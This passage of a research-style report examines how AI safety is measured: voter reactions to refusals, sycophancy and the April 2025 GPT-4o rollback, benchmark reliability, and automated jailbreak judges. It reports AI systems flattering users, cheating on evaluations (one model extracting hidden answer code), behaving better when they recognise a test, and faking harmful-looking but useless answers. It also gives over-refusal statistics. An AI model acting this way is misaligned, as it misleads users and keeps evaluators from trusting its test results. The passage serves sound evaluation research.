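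Voters may have good reason to dislike many of these refusals. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged only 30% of the prompts that led to an ethical refusal. Some of the unflagged prompts asked for lighthearted jokes or help with cheating in video games, so voters were partly punishing over-refusal. Refusals won 11% of the time on flagged prompts and 7% on the others. But even when the filter flagged a prompt for illegal activity, voters chose the other response 34% of the time and the refusal 15%.

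The wording of a refusal also affects how people rate it. Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate 9 percentage points higher. So two models that refuse the same requests can get different ratings because one explains its refusals better.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied what people do after a refusal, which an Arena vote doesn't show. The study used the randomness in chat models' responses, since a model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal cut the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect.

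This is better evidence of causation than the Arena votes, although the nearly identical prompts could still differ in some way that affects both the model and the user. A user's departure also isn't always a bad result, since someone who wanted help with a crime may leave because the refusal worked.

Refusals alone also don't decide a model's popularity. *User preferences for large language model refusals*, an analysis of Arena votes from the London School of Economics, finds that proprietary models refuse more often than open ones but give better answers and have larger market shares. A cautious model can make up for the votes it loses on risky prompts by doing well on other prompts. That may be one reason *PropensityBench* found almost no correlation between Arena ratings and safety, rather than a clearly negative one.

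### Agreement and confidence

Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with the user. A model is sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear even when the users are wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness, using GPT-4 to describe each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. But people also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

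Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which learns to predict the choices raters would make. Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 2's preference model on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a plain correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the persuasive answer, which was the best of 4,096 attempts, while the correction gave no details. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

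Human raters also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up, so those who didn't know the answer could judge only how convincing each response sounded. In a later experiment, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with hallucinations (invented answers) than with refusals. Explaining refusals raised average satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were infrequent.

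Training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong habit in a model. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. By the formula for d, a preference model that has learned this will score the agreeable answer 0.2 higher. Training then pushes the assistant towards high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the standard version of this method, the best trade-off multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by

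e^(0.2/β),

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. If β is 0.05, an assistant that originally agreed half the time will end up agreeing 98% of the time. Real training has other rewards that can push the other way. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers with the Claude 2 preference model, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

Recent measurements suggest that the preference for agreement is modest and depends on who is voting. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared how often people preferred the more agreeable answer with how often they preferred the less agreeable one, using three collections of human votes. In the Arena data, the figures were 28.4% and 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points.

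| Source of votes | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to the site) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Agreeing with a valid claim is usually correct, so the middle column is not a concern. The last column is more worrying, at least for the Arena, where voters clearly favoured answers that agreed with bad moral claims. Raters for Community Alignment, which is designed to study people's differing values, slightly preferred answers that agreed less. The three collections contain different prompts and responses, so differences in raters and their instructions may not fully explain the contrast.

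Researchers also disagree about whether preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' scores on three sycophancy tests were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues attribute more of the sycophancy to the example answers that developers use at an earlier stage of training.

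Developers sometimes take those examples from existing models, which may have had preference training, so human ratings could still be an indirect cause of sycophancy. But even if ratings don't cause it, they can reveal it only when voters clearly penalise it, and voters in the Arena data tend to reward it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

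Most of the evidence before the launch had looked good. The model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test (a trial comparing two versions) seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. However, OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked its testers to look for sycophancy, and none of its launch checks tested for it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly measured whether the model would help malicious users, and a model can flatter people without doing that. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model.

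The update included a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the new reward contributed.

Another possible cause was ChatGPT's memory of its users, which OpenAI had seen worsen sycophancy in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested something similar on 14 models and found that adding a matching user profile directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

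By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see the problem in usage data and user feedback. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the old version that took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". It later promised to block launches over problems like this, even when A/B tests look good.

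User feedback therefore favoured the update at first and later helped to reveal its problems. The A/B test may have missed the complaints because it was small. But a thumbs-up also rates only one reply, and flattery that is pleasant once can become irritating or harmful over many conversations. Yang and colleagues cite studies linking sycophantic models to dependence, overconfidence and less willingness to act for the good of others. Someone choosing between two answers would be unlikely to notice these effects, and the last one also affects people who never used the model.

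### Why Anthropic collected two kinds of rating

A rater who chooses the "better" answer to a harmful request has to weigh usefulness against harm. Suppose the rater chooses whichever response has the higher value of

helpfulness + λ × harmlessness,

where λ is the weight the rater gives to avoiding harm. A full answer scores 2 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, and a refusal scores −1 and 2. The rater will prefer the full answer if 2 − 3λ is greater than −1 + 2λ, which means that λ is below 0.6. The vote shows only which side of 0.6 the rater is on. With separate ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, a developer can choose the weight deliberately.

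*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic project that collected ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, which the researchers treated as the worse one.

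The two sets of ratings conflicted sharply. A preference model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. If the sets had been unrelated, it would have been right about half the time, so it must have learned something from the first set that was misleading on the second. For example, a model trained on helpfulness may have learned to rate complying above refusing, which is wrong when the request is for help with a bank robbery.

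Training on a mixture of both sets largely solved this problem. The resulting preference models could reward help with ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones, and larger models depended less on the exact mixture. Assistants trained only on helpfulness ratings were far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour than those trained on both sets. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes the assistants trained on both as significantly more harmless.

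### Asking raters about safety

Anthropic's results are good evidence that human judgements can improve safety when raters consider harm. The violation counts for Llama 2 also came from raters judging safety directly, unlike the preference ratings that Schaeffer and colleagues used.

Developers can also add a safety check to ordinary feedback. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model trained on users' reactions in real conversations. When an assistant refuses a request, a separate language model checks whether the request was harmful, so that a justified refusal isn't automatically counted as a mistake because it annoyed the user.

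When people are asked to rate the ethics of a chatbot's response, they may instead rate how the response felt to receive. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants rated how ethically appropriate chatbots' responses were. The type of response, such as a direct refusal or a partial answer, accounted for about 22% of the variation in these ratings, while the user's intent accounted for only 0.04%.

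Raters also disagree about what is harmful. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers interpret "harmless" for themselves, and the reviewers in Anthropic's early red-teaming study often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. Arena voters seem to judge refusals differently depending on the type of harm, since ethical refusals won 15% of the time on prompts flagged for illegal activity but only 5% on those flagged for violence. Pasch cautions that such attitudes vary with culture and setting, and that a service open to children may need stricter rules than its adult users would choose.

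Averaging hides this disagreement just as it hides rare failures. Suppose 70% of votes favour a joke over a refusal to tell it. Every rater might be unsure and choose the joke 70% of the time, or 30% of raters might belong to the group the joke insults and always choose the refusal. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same score difference in both cases, d = ln(70/30), or about 0.85. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative raters and checking separately how they vote on different kinds of claim, which would make it easier to tell the two cases apart.

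## How much of the weak correlation comes from faulty measurement?

Faulty measurement probably makes some safety scores look less closely tied to general ability than they are. It does not explain well why some scores fall as ability rises, because random error weakens a correlation but does not reverse it. Only an error that changes with ability can reverse a trend, and a few errors in safety testing may change in this way.

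### How a strong relation can look weak

A measured score is a true score plus some error. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from true differences between models. Random errors in two tests don't rise and fall together, so on average they leave the top half of the formula for Pearson's r unchanged. But they widen the spread of both scores in the bottom half, which gives

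r_observed = r_true × √(R_ability × R_safety),

where the two Rs are reliabilities. Suppose the true correlation is 0.7, the ability score has a reliability of 0.95, and the safety score has a reliability of 0.4. The observed correlation will be about 0.43.

A short test can easily be that unreliable. In a hypothetical group of models, the average rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests is 10%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points between models. On a test of 50 requests, luck alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, so the reliability is about 0.4. With 1,000 requests, it would be 0.93. MMLU is far longer, and models' scores on it can differ by tens of points, so luck matters much less on that test.

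A correlation also shrinks when the models are too similar in ability. If u is the spread of ability among the models compared, as a fraction of the full spread, then

r_restricted = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

When u is 0.4, a correlation of 0.7 falls to about 0.37. It falls because ability varies less, while its effect on safety and the variation in everything else that affects safety stay the same.

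The two problems compound, because a narrow range shrinks the true differences between models and leaves the errors as large as they were. With both at work in this example, the observed correlation would be only about 0.17, and a study of 13 models would usually miss it. (A narrow range isn't always a fault, though. A buyer choosing among five leading models wants to know how ability and safety are related in those five.)

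Ceiling effects are a third cause of lost information. If a test is so easy that many models get a perfect score, it can't show which of them is safest. If the true scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.7 falls to about 0.60 when half the models get a perfect score, and to 0.36 when 90% do.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang and colleagues used three jailbreak templates. On one of them, 11 of 22 models reached the scoring ceiling by refusing every request. When scores were averaged over all three templates, no model was at the ceiling. The jailbreak scores' correlation with AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, then rose from 0.50 to 0.72 after adjustment for general ability.

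### One model in several operating states

A safety score can also depend on instructions unrelated to safety. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested seven small open models against three published attacks. They changed only the system prompt, which gave the model one of five personalities. In 18 of the 21 model-attack pairs, at least one personality raised the attack success rate above the default. In the most extreme case, telling Llama 2 7B to be conscientious raised the rate from 2% to 58%.

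The count of 18 is close to what chance would produce. If the default and the five personalities were all equally likely to have the highest success rate, one of the personalities would beat the default in five out of six pairings on average, or 17.5 of the 21. Some personalities also made attacks much less successful. One attack on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 54% of the time in the default state and 2% of the time under one of the personalities.

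The size of the changes is better evidence. With 50 requests per test, a rise from 2% to 58% means 29 successes instead of 1, which luck can't plausibly explain. Ordinary role prompts shared online also had large effects. On Llama 2 13B, where one attack normally succeeded 14% of the time, a "philosophy tutor" prompt raised the success rate by 50 percentage points and a "performance engineer" prompt lowered it by 10.

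A correlation with ability depends on how the models rank against each other. Park and colleagues list one attack's success rate for every model in every state, and the ranking in the default state correlates with the ranking in each of the others at 0.92 to 0.96. The ranking is this stable because the models were so far apart. In the default state, the attack succeeded 2% and 14% of the time against the two Llama 2 models and at least 88% of the time against the other five. The order of the two Llama 2 models reversed in three of the five personalities. Operating states therefore probably add little error when models' success rates are far apart, and much more when they are close. All seven models date from 2023 and 2024.

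### Automated judges

Most jailbreak tests use a language model to judge whether each response is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares such judges with 6,642 human labels of responses from four open models. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the four judges averaged only slightly better than guessing. One of them, JailJudge, scored between 0.48 and 0.64 on responses from Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

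These figures greatly understate how often the judges would be right across all responses, because people labelled only those that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals, which are the easiest to classify.

Even a low false-alarm rate can make a test that allows many tries unreliable. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1 harmless response in 1,000. A model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to fail on 63% of requests after 1,000 tries per request, and on nearly all of them after 10,000. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that can make up to 10,000 tries per request had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

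Whether judge error distorts a correlation depends on whether it is the same for every model. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses and misses a share m of harmful ones, a model with a true rate p of harmful responses gets a measured rate of

f + (1 − f − m) × p.

When f and m are the same for all models and add up to less than 1, the judge doesn't favour any model, and the measured rates keep the models in the right order. But the differences between models shrink, so chance has a larger effect on the measured ranking.

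In practice, the error differs between models. The HarmBench judge was right about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to unaltered requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes such as a different writing style could add up to 24 percentage points to the share of harmful responses that a judge missed. Suppose two models both respond harmfully 30% of the time, but because they write differently, the judge misses 5% of one model's harmful responses and 29% of the other's. The second model will look safer, with a measured rate of 21.3% compared with 28.5% for the first.

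Judges also disagree with one another. *PandaGuard* (2025) compares a simple rule-based judge with several language-model judges, using an agreement measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rule-based judge scored only 0.07 to 0.13 against the language models, which agreed moderately with one another.

Averages over many responses are more stable than single verdicts. When Wang and colleagues replaced the judge, the models' new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.98 in their jailbreak test and 0.97 in their test of blackmail and leaking. This makes it unlikely that a careless choice of judge produced their weak correlations with ability. The scores could still be wrong, because judges can share the same mistakes. On some requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels.

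### Do safety benchmarks rank models alike?

If two tests measure the same thing, their correlation gives a rough idea of their reliability. By the formula above, the correlation can't exceed √(R₁ × R₂) except by chance. The refusal tests HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, so at least one of them must have a reliability of 0.89 or more, and neither can be below 0.79. Tests of refusal can therefore be quite reliable, although these two both use language models as judges, so shared judge errors may account for some of the agreement.

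A low correlation between tests can mean that they are unreliable or that they measure different things. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then dropped four on which the leading models barely differed from the middling ones and four whose results depended heavily on formatting. Benchmarks of the same general ability, such as reasoning, consistently ranked the models alike, but benchmarks of the same safety concept often didn't. Among tests of refusal, of bias, and of the ability to detect unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative. The pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024.

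A shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared target concept did. Rankings for racial bias and gender bias within one benchmark were more alike than rankings for gender bias from two different benchmarks. A concept such as bias may have several parts that vary separately, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety tests are badly made.

Safety benchmarks for agents show the same disagreement. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models on four benchmarks and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. W was 0.10, slightly less agreement than expected by chance, since random rankings on four tests would average 0.25. The four benchmarks cover different risks, including harmful tasks, prompt injection, and breaking rules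 to reach a goal, and there is no strong reason to expect a model that resists one to resist the others.

Even an apparent trade-off between two risks can come from testing too few models. Wang and colleagues at first used seven models and found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm scores and how well models recognise safe behaviour in records of agents' actions. The correlation was 0.02 when they used 18 models.

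Averaging tests of different concepts can hide real agreement. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares a test that generates new harmful prompts with an average of older tests and finds almost no correlation between the two rankings (−0.04). The average combines tests of refusal, which the new test also measures, with tests of content moderation, which correlate negatively with the new test. A safety average like this could also look unrelated to general ability even if each of its parts were clearly related to general ability.

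Some behaviour may depend on the situation. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites an experiment with six models in six settings, in which how much a model manipulated people in one setting barely predicted how much it did so in another (the average correlation was 0.055). The researchers who ran the experiment concluded that models have no stable tendency to manipulate. Six models are too few to be sure, but if the researchers are right, a more precise test in one setting wouldn't better predict manipulation in the others.

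### What 210 benchmarks leave out

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., January 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found three main faults. First, 81% test only for known kinds of failure, mostly with prompts fixed in advance. Second, 79% rely mainly or entirely on a pass rate, usually without a confidence interval. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, and only 14 of those justify the distinction. Third, many treat a stand-in such as the refusal rate as if it measured real-world harm.

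The missing confidence intervals matter most here, because without them readers can't tell how much of the difference between two models is due to chance. The other faults would remain even if every test were perfectly reliable. For example, a test can measure resistance to last year's jailbreaks precisely but predict resistance to this year's poorly.

The review makes ten recommendations. They include stating which risks a benchmark doesn't cover, searching for unknown failures, grading severity on a principled scale, and weighting each failure rate by how often people make that kind of request:

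calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests.

Suppose a model answers 10% of the harmful requests in a category that makes up 1 in 10,000 real requests, and 2% in a category that makes up 1 in 100. The second category produces 20 times as many harmful answers, though the model looks safer on it in an ordinary test. Weighting failure rates by how often each category occurs is a sensible way to estimate harm in everyday use. It works less well for estimating harm from attackers, because an attacker chooses the category, and a very rare request can be by far the most dangerous.

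### Recognising a test

Random error affects all models alike on average. Some distortions depend on the model, and these are more troubling because more capable models may be more prone to them.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. If it misbehaves in a share p of ordinary cases but behaves well in the share q of test cases it recognises, its measured rate of misbehaviour is p × (1 − q). Suppose two models both misbehave 20% of the time in real use, but one recognises 10% of test cases and the other 40%. Their measured rates are 18% and 12%. If recognition rises with ability, capable models will look safer than they are, and the tests could hide a real decline in safety.

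There is evidence that current models often recognise tests, but less evidence of how much this changes their behaviour. In Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra often mentioned being evaluated. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests leading models, saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

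Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, which is one possible explanation for Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks.

### Harmful answers that are useless on purpose

Another distortion makes models look more dangerous than they are. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes models that respond to harmful requests with answers that sound harmful but don't help, because they contain deliberate errors such as calling for chemicals that don't exist. Automated judges count these answers as successful jailbreaks.

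The researchers first gave more than 80 models harmful requests and an explicit choice between refusing, complying, and pretending to comply. Many preferred to pretend, while others, such as GPT-5 and Kimi K2, almost never did. Willingness to pretend correlated only weakly with general ability (0.21 across 41 models), and the correlation wasn't statistically significant.

The researchers then told the models to write answers that only looked harmful, to test how convincing they could be. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes, and the fakes fooled every judge tested, including two designed to distinguish compliance from accuracy. Classifiers that use a model's internal activity could detect the deception, but outsiders can't use them on models whose developers keep the parameters private.

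Fakes alone could make safety scores fall as capability rises. In the invented example below, the more capable models are safer but get lower safety scores because the judge counts fakes as harmful.

| Model | Genuinely harmful answers | Convincing fakes | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Middling | 8% | 6% | 14% |
| More capable | 6% | 12% | 18% |

It isn't clear how often models fake in ordinary tests, where nobody offers them the option. The weak link between willingness and ability also makes it doubtful that fakes explain a trend across many developers. They might explain a trend within a single model family, since the share of fakes among Gemini models rose with both size and generation.

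### When the capability score is wrong

Errors in the ability score also matter. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tried to estimate this for GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. For example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer to a task.

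| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models.

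Models other than Sol cheat too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates ranged from 7.8% of test runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 9.1%. These are minimum figures, because the automated monitor AISI used can miss cases. Asking the models about their cheating didn't help much, since they described it as wrong less than half the time.

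AISI found no clear link between cheating and ability, and attributes the differences between models largely to how developers train them. It reviews transcripts by hand, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated its published results.

Unlike most errors, undetected cheating can affect both the capability score and the safety score. It raises a model's capability score, and the same habit of breaking rules lowers its score on a test of whether it stays within its limits. This would create a negative correlation even if ability and safety were unrelated. If testers count cheating as failure, it lowers both scores and biases the correlation upward. The effect on the older studies is probably small, because a model can't cheat on MMLU by attacking the computer that runs the test. A rank correlation also depends only on the order of the models, so a time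 horizon of 270 hours would move Sol up by a few places at most.

### Which divergences could error explain?

Reversing the first formula gives the true correlation implied by an observed one. The table shows this calculation for four earlier results, assuming the ability score has a reliability of 0.95. Positive numbers mean that more capable models are safer.

| Safety test | Observed correlation | True value if safety reliability is 0.9 | If it is 0.4 |
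|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak templates, 41 models | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Prompt-injection competition, 13 models | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks, 40 models | −0.16 | −0.17 | −0.26 |
| Sycophancy, 26 models | −0.67 | −0.72 | −1.09 |

The last value is impossible, so the sycophancy test must have been more reliable than 0.4, unless luck exaggerated the correlation.

The weak positive results are the easiest to explain by measurement error. But random error alone is unlikely to shrink a correlation of 0.7 to the 0.34 in the first row, because the jailbreak test's reliability would have to be as low as about 0.25. The test's correlation of 0.72 with AgentHarm suggests a reliability of at least 0.52, which would put its true correlation with ability at 0.48 or less. That estimate is rough because it is based on 19 models.

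The prompt-injection competition had about 20,000 attempts per model, so luck in individual attempts hardly matters. A narrow range of ability is a better explanation, since most of the 13 models were recent products of large developers. If their spread in ability was only 40% of the spread across all models, a correlation of 0.31 among them would correspond to 0.63 across all models. However, Ren and colleagues' 26 chat models covered a very wide range, and the more capable ones were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak. A narrow range also can't explain why ETHICS scores rose steeply with ability in that study while jailbreak scores didn't, because both tests used mostly the same models.

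Random error is a less likely explanation for the negative results. In the first formula, it multiplies the true correlation by a number between 0 and 1, so it can't change the sign. Luck can produce a negative value in a tiny sample, but this quickly becomes unlikely as the number of models grows. If error had weakened a true correlation of 0.7 to 0.43, fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples of 26 independent models would show a correlation of −0.4 or lower.

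To get a reliably negative correlation from a positive relation, the error must depend on the models. Write A for true ability, S for true safety, and e and d for the errors in measuring them. The covariance, which has the same sign as the correlation, is then

Cov(A + e, S + d) = Cov(A, S) + Cov(A, d) + Cov(e, S) + Cov(e, d).

If the errors are random, the last three terms are zero on average. Cov(A, d) would be negative if convincing fakes became more common as ability increased, and positive if test recognition increased with ability. Undetected cheating can make the last two terms negative.

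Desai and colleagues found what looks like a real example of faulty measurement in a fairness test from DecodingTrust. The test asks a model to guess from details such as race, gender and education whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and it penalises gaps between groups. A model that knows more about real inequality may show larger gaps, and scores on the test fall as scores on knowledge benchmarks rise. The MASK honesty test may have a milder version of the same problem, because it can catch a larger share of lies from larger models than from smaller ones.

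The sycophancy result has no comparable known flaw. It doesn't depend on requests that a model could pretend to fulfil, and random error would only have made it look weaker. Among the chat models of 2024 and earlier, the more capable ones probably did tend to agree with users more.

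## Can safety and robustness be measured cheaply?

Cheap tests can measure safety and robustness only in part. A few dozen responses can be enough to estimate roughly how a model would score on an existing safety test, but not to establish that failures are rare or that a skilled attacker would fail. Cheap tests are most useful for deciding what to test more thoroughly.

### The price of showing that failures are rare

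Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs, and testers try n inputs drawn independently. They will see no failures with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that still gives a clean run 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a model completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n when n is large. Ten trials without a failure leave open a rate as high as 26%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a model can miss a 0.1% target even when its true failure rate is well below that. For example, a model that fails on 0.01% of inputs has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials.

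Generating responses to short requests is cheap. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, report spending about $1,000 on 1.5 million responses, so 3,000 would cost about $2. Running agents for hours costs far more, as does paying people to check for an automated judge's false alarms.

The bound applies only to inputs from the same source as the trials, so answering three thousand customer questions without a failure is no evidence of how a model would handle the inputs an attacker would find.

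### Predicting safety from general benchmarks

The cheapest method is to predict missing benchmark results from existing scores, and it works well. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a new model's scores from those of earlier models and a few of its own. The test covered 27 reasoning models, and each prediction used only data from before the model's release. The median error fell from 9.2 points with one known score to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. A few scores from the new model helped more than data on additional older models.

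Safety is harder to predict from general ability because the two are less closely related. If their correlation is r, the typical error of a straight-line prediction is √(1 − r²) times the spread of the safety scores. In the largest recent comparison of general ability with resistance to jailbreak templates, r was 0.34, which makes the error only 6% smaller than if every model were predicted to have the average safety score. Halving the error would take a correlation of 0.87. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted their regression to Llama 2 models, which all come from one developer, so it is not evidence that benchmarks can predict safety better across developers.

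In that comparison, safety was easier to predict from a model's developer than from the model's ability, but a developer's next model can behave differently, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. Predictions from general benchmarks are also easy to manipulate. For example, training a model on mathematics would raise its predicted safety without changing what it refuses.

### Choosing a few informative questions

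Most questions in a safety benchmark reveal little about any one model, because nearly every model passes them or nearly every model fails them. Item response theory, the approach from educational testing that gives the ability curve σ(a(θ − b)), can pick out the useful ones. Researchers first fit the difficulty b and sharpness a of each question to many models' answers. If a model has probability P of passing a question, the question's information about that model is

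I = a²P(1 − P).

Information is highest when P is a half. With a = 2, a request that the model refuses half the time has an information value of 1, and one that it refuses 99% of the time has a value of 0.04, so 25 requests of the second kind provide as much information as one of the first. In an adaptive test, the evaluator starts with a guess about the model, sends the most informative request, updates the guess and repeats.

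Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* on six benchmarks with 29 to 82 models each. They estimated the questions' parameters from most of the models' results, then checked whether a short test ranked ten other models in the same order as the full benchmark. The last two columns give the average rank correlation with the full results.

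| Benchmark | Questions in full | Questions used | Adaptive choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP, biology | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Six selected questions worked very well on AIR-Bench, but with 38 questions, random selection was nearly as good. On HarmBench, random selection was as good even for the smallest subsets, and on SafetyBench it was much better for larger ones.

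Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a similar result with up to 192 models. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, score estimates from ten adaptively chosen questions had 18–34% less error than estimates from ten random ones. With 50 questions, random choice was at least as accurate on five of their eight benchmarks. Much of the saving therefore comes from asking fewer questions, however testers choose them.

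Ten questions can be enough to rank a model, because the fitted curves use results from all the models tested before it, but they can't establish that its failures are rare. Without those earlier results, ten safe answers are still compatible with a failure rate of 26%. The curves are a good guide only if the same questions are hard for the new model as for the old ones. Both studies used randomly chosen test models, so neither shows whether the method works on later generations. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that a question's estimated difficulty and sharpness depend on the set of models used to fit them. A developer could also train on a short fixed test if its questions became public.

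The fitted curves can help catch some kinds of gaming, because a model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones stands out. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible, which makes a model look safer than it is. When the extra caution covered only one category of harm or followed a trigger phrase, checking the answers against the curves flagged at least 80% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. The check caught only 35% of runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because those answers look like a stricter model's. Comparing the result with the model's own earlier score caught 84% of them. These models were following a prompt, and a model trained to evade the checks might be harder to catch.

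### Replaying stored attacks

Replaying a stored attack takes one run and no new human effort. If the attack works, it proves a weakness. A failure is less informative because a new attack may still succeed, as CAISI's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed.

The choice of stored attacks also favours some models, as the replays after Gray Swan's competition showed. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) partly addresses this with a shared pool of prompts. An automated auditor questions several specially trained models, the researchers keep the 50 most worrying prompts from each, and every model answers the whole pool. But the original model contributes no prompts, so none were selected for their effect on it, and it has the same advantage as a new model in any replay.

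Developers can easily train against stored attacks, and should, since the attacks are real. They can then rerun those attacks to confirm that they fixed the old weaknesses, but the results are a poor measure of robustness to new attacks.

### Automated auditors

Automated attackers can search for new weaknesses. One widely used tool is Petri, an auditing framework from Anthropic. A researcher describes a behaviour to look for, and an auditor model invents a scenario, simulates tools, and holds a conversation with the model under test. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript.

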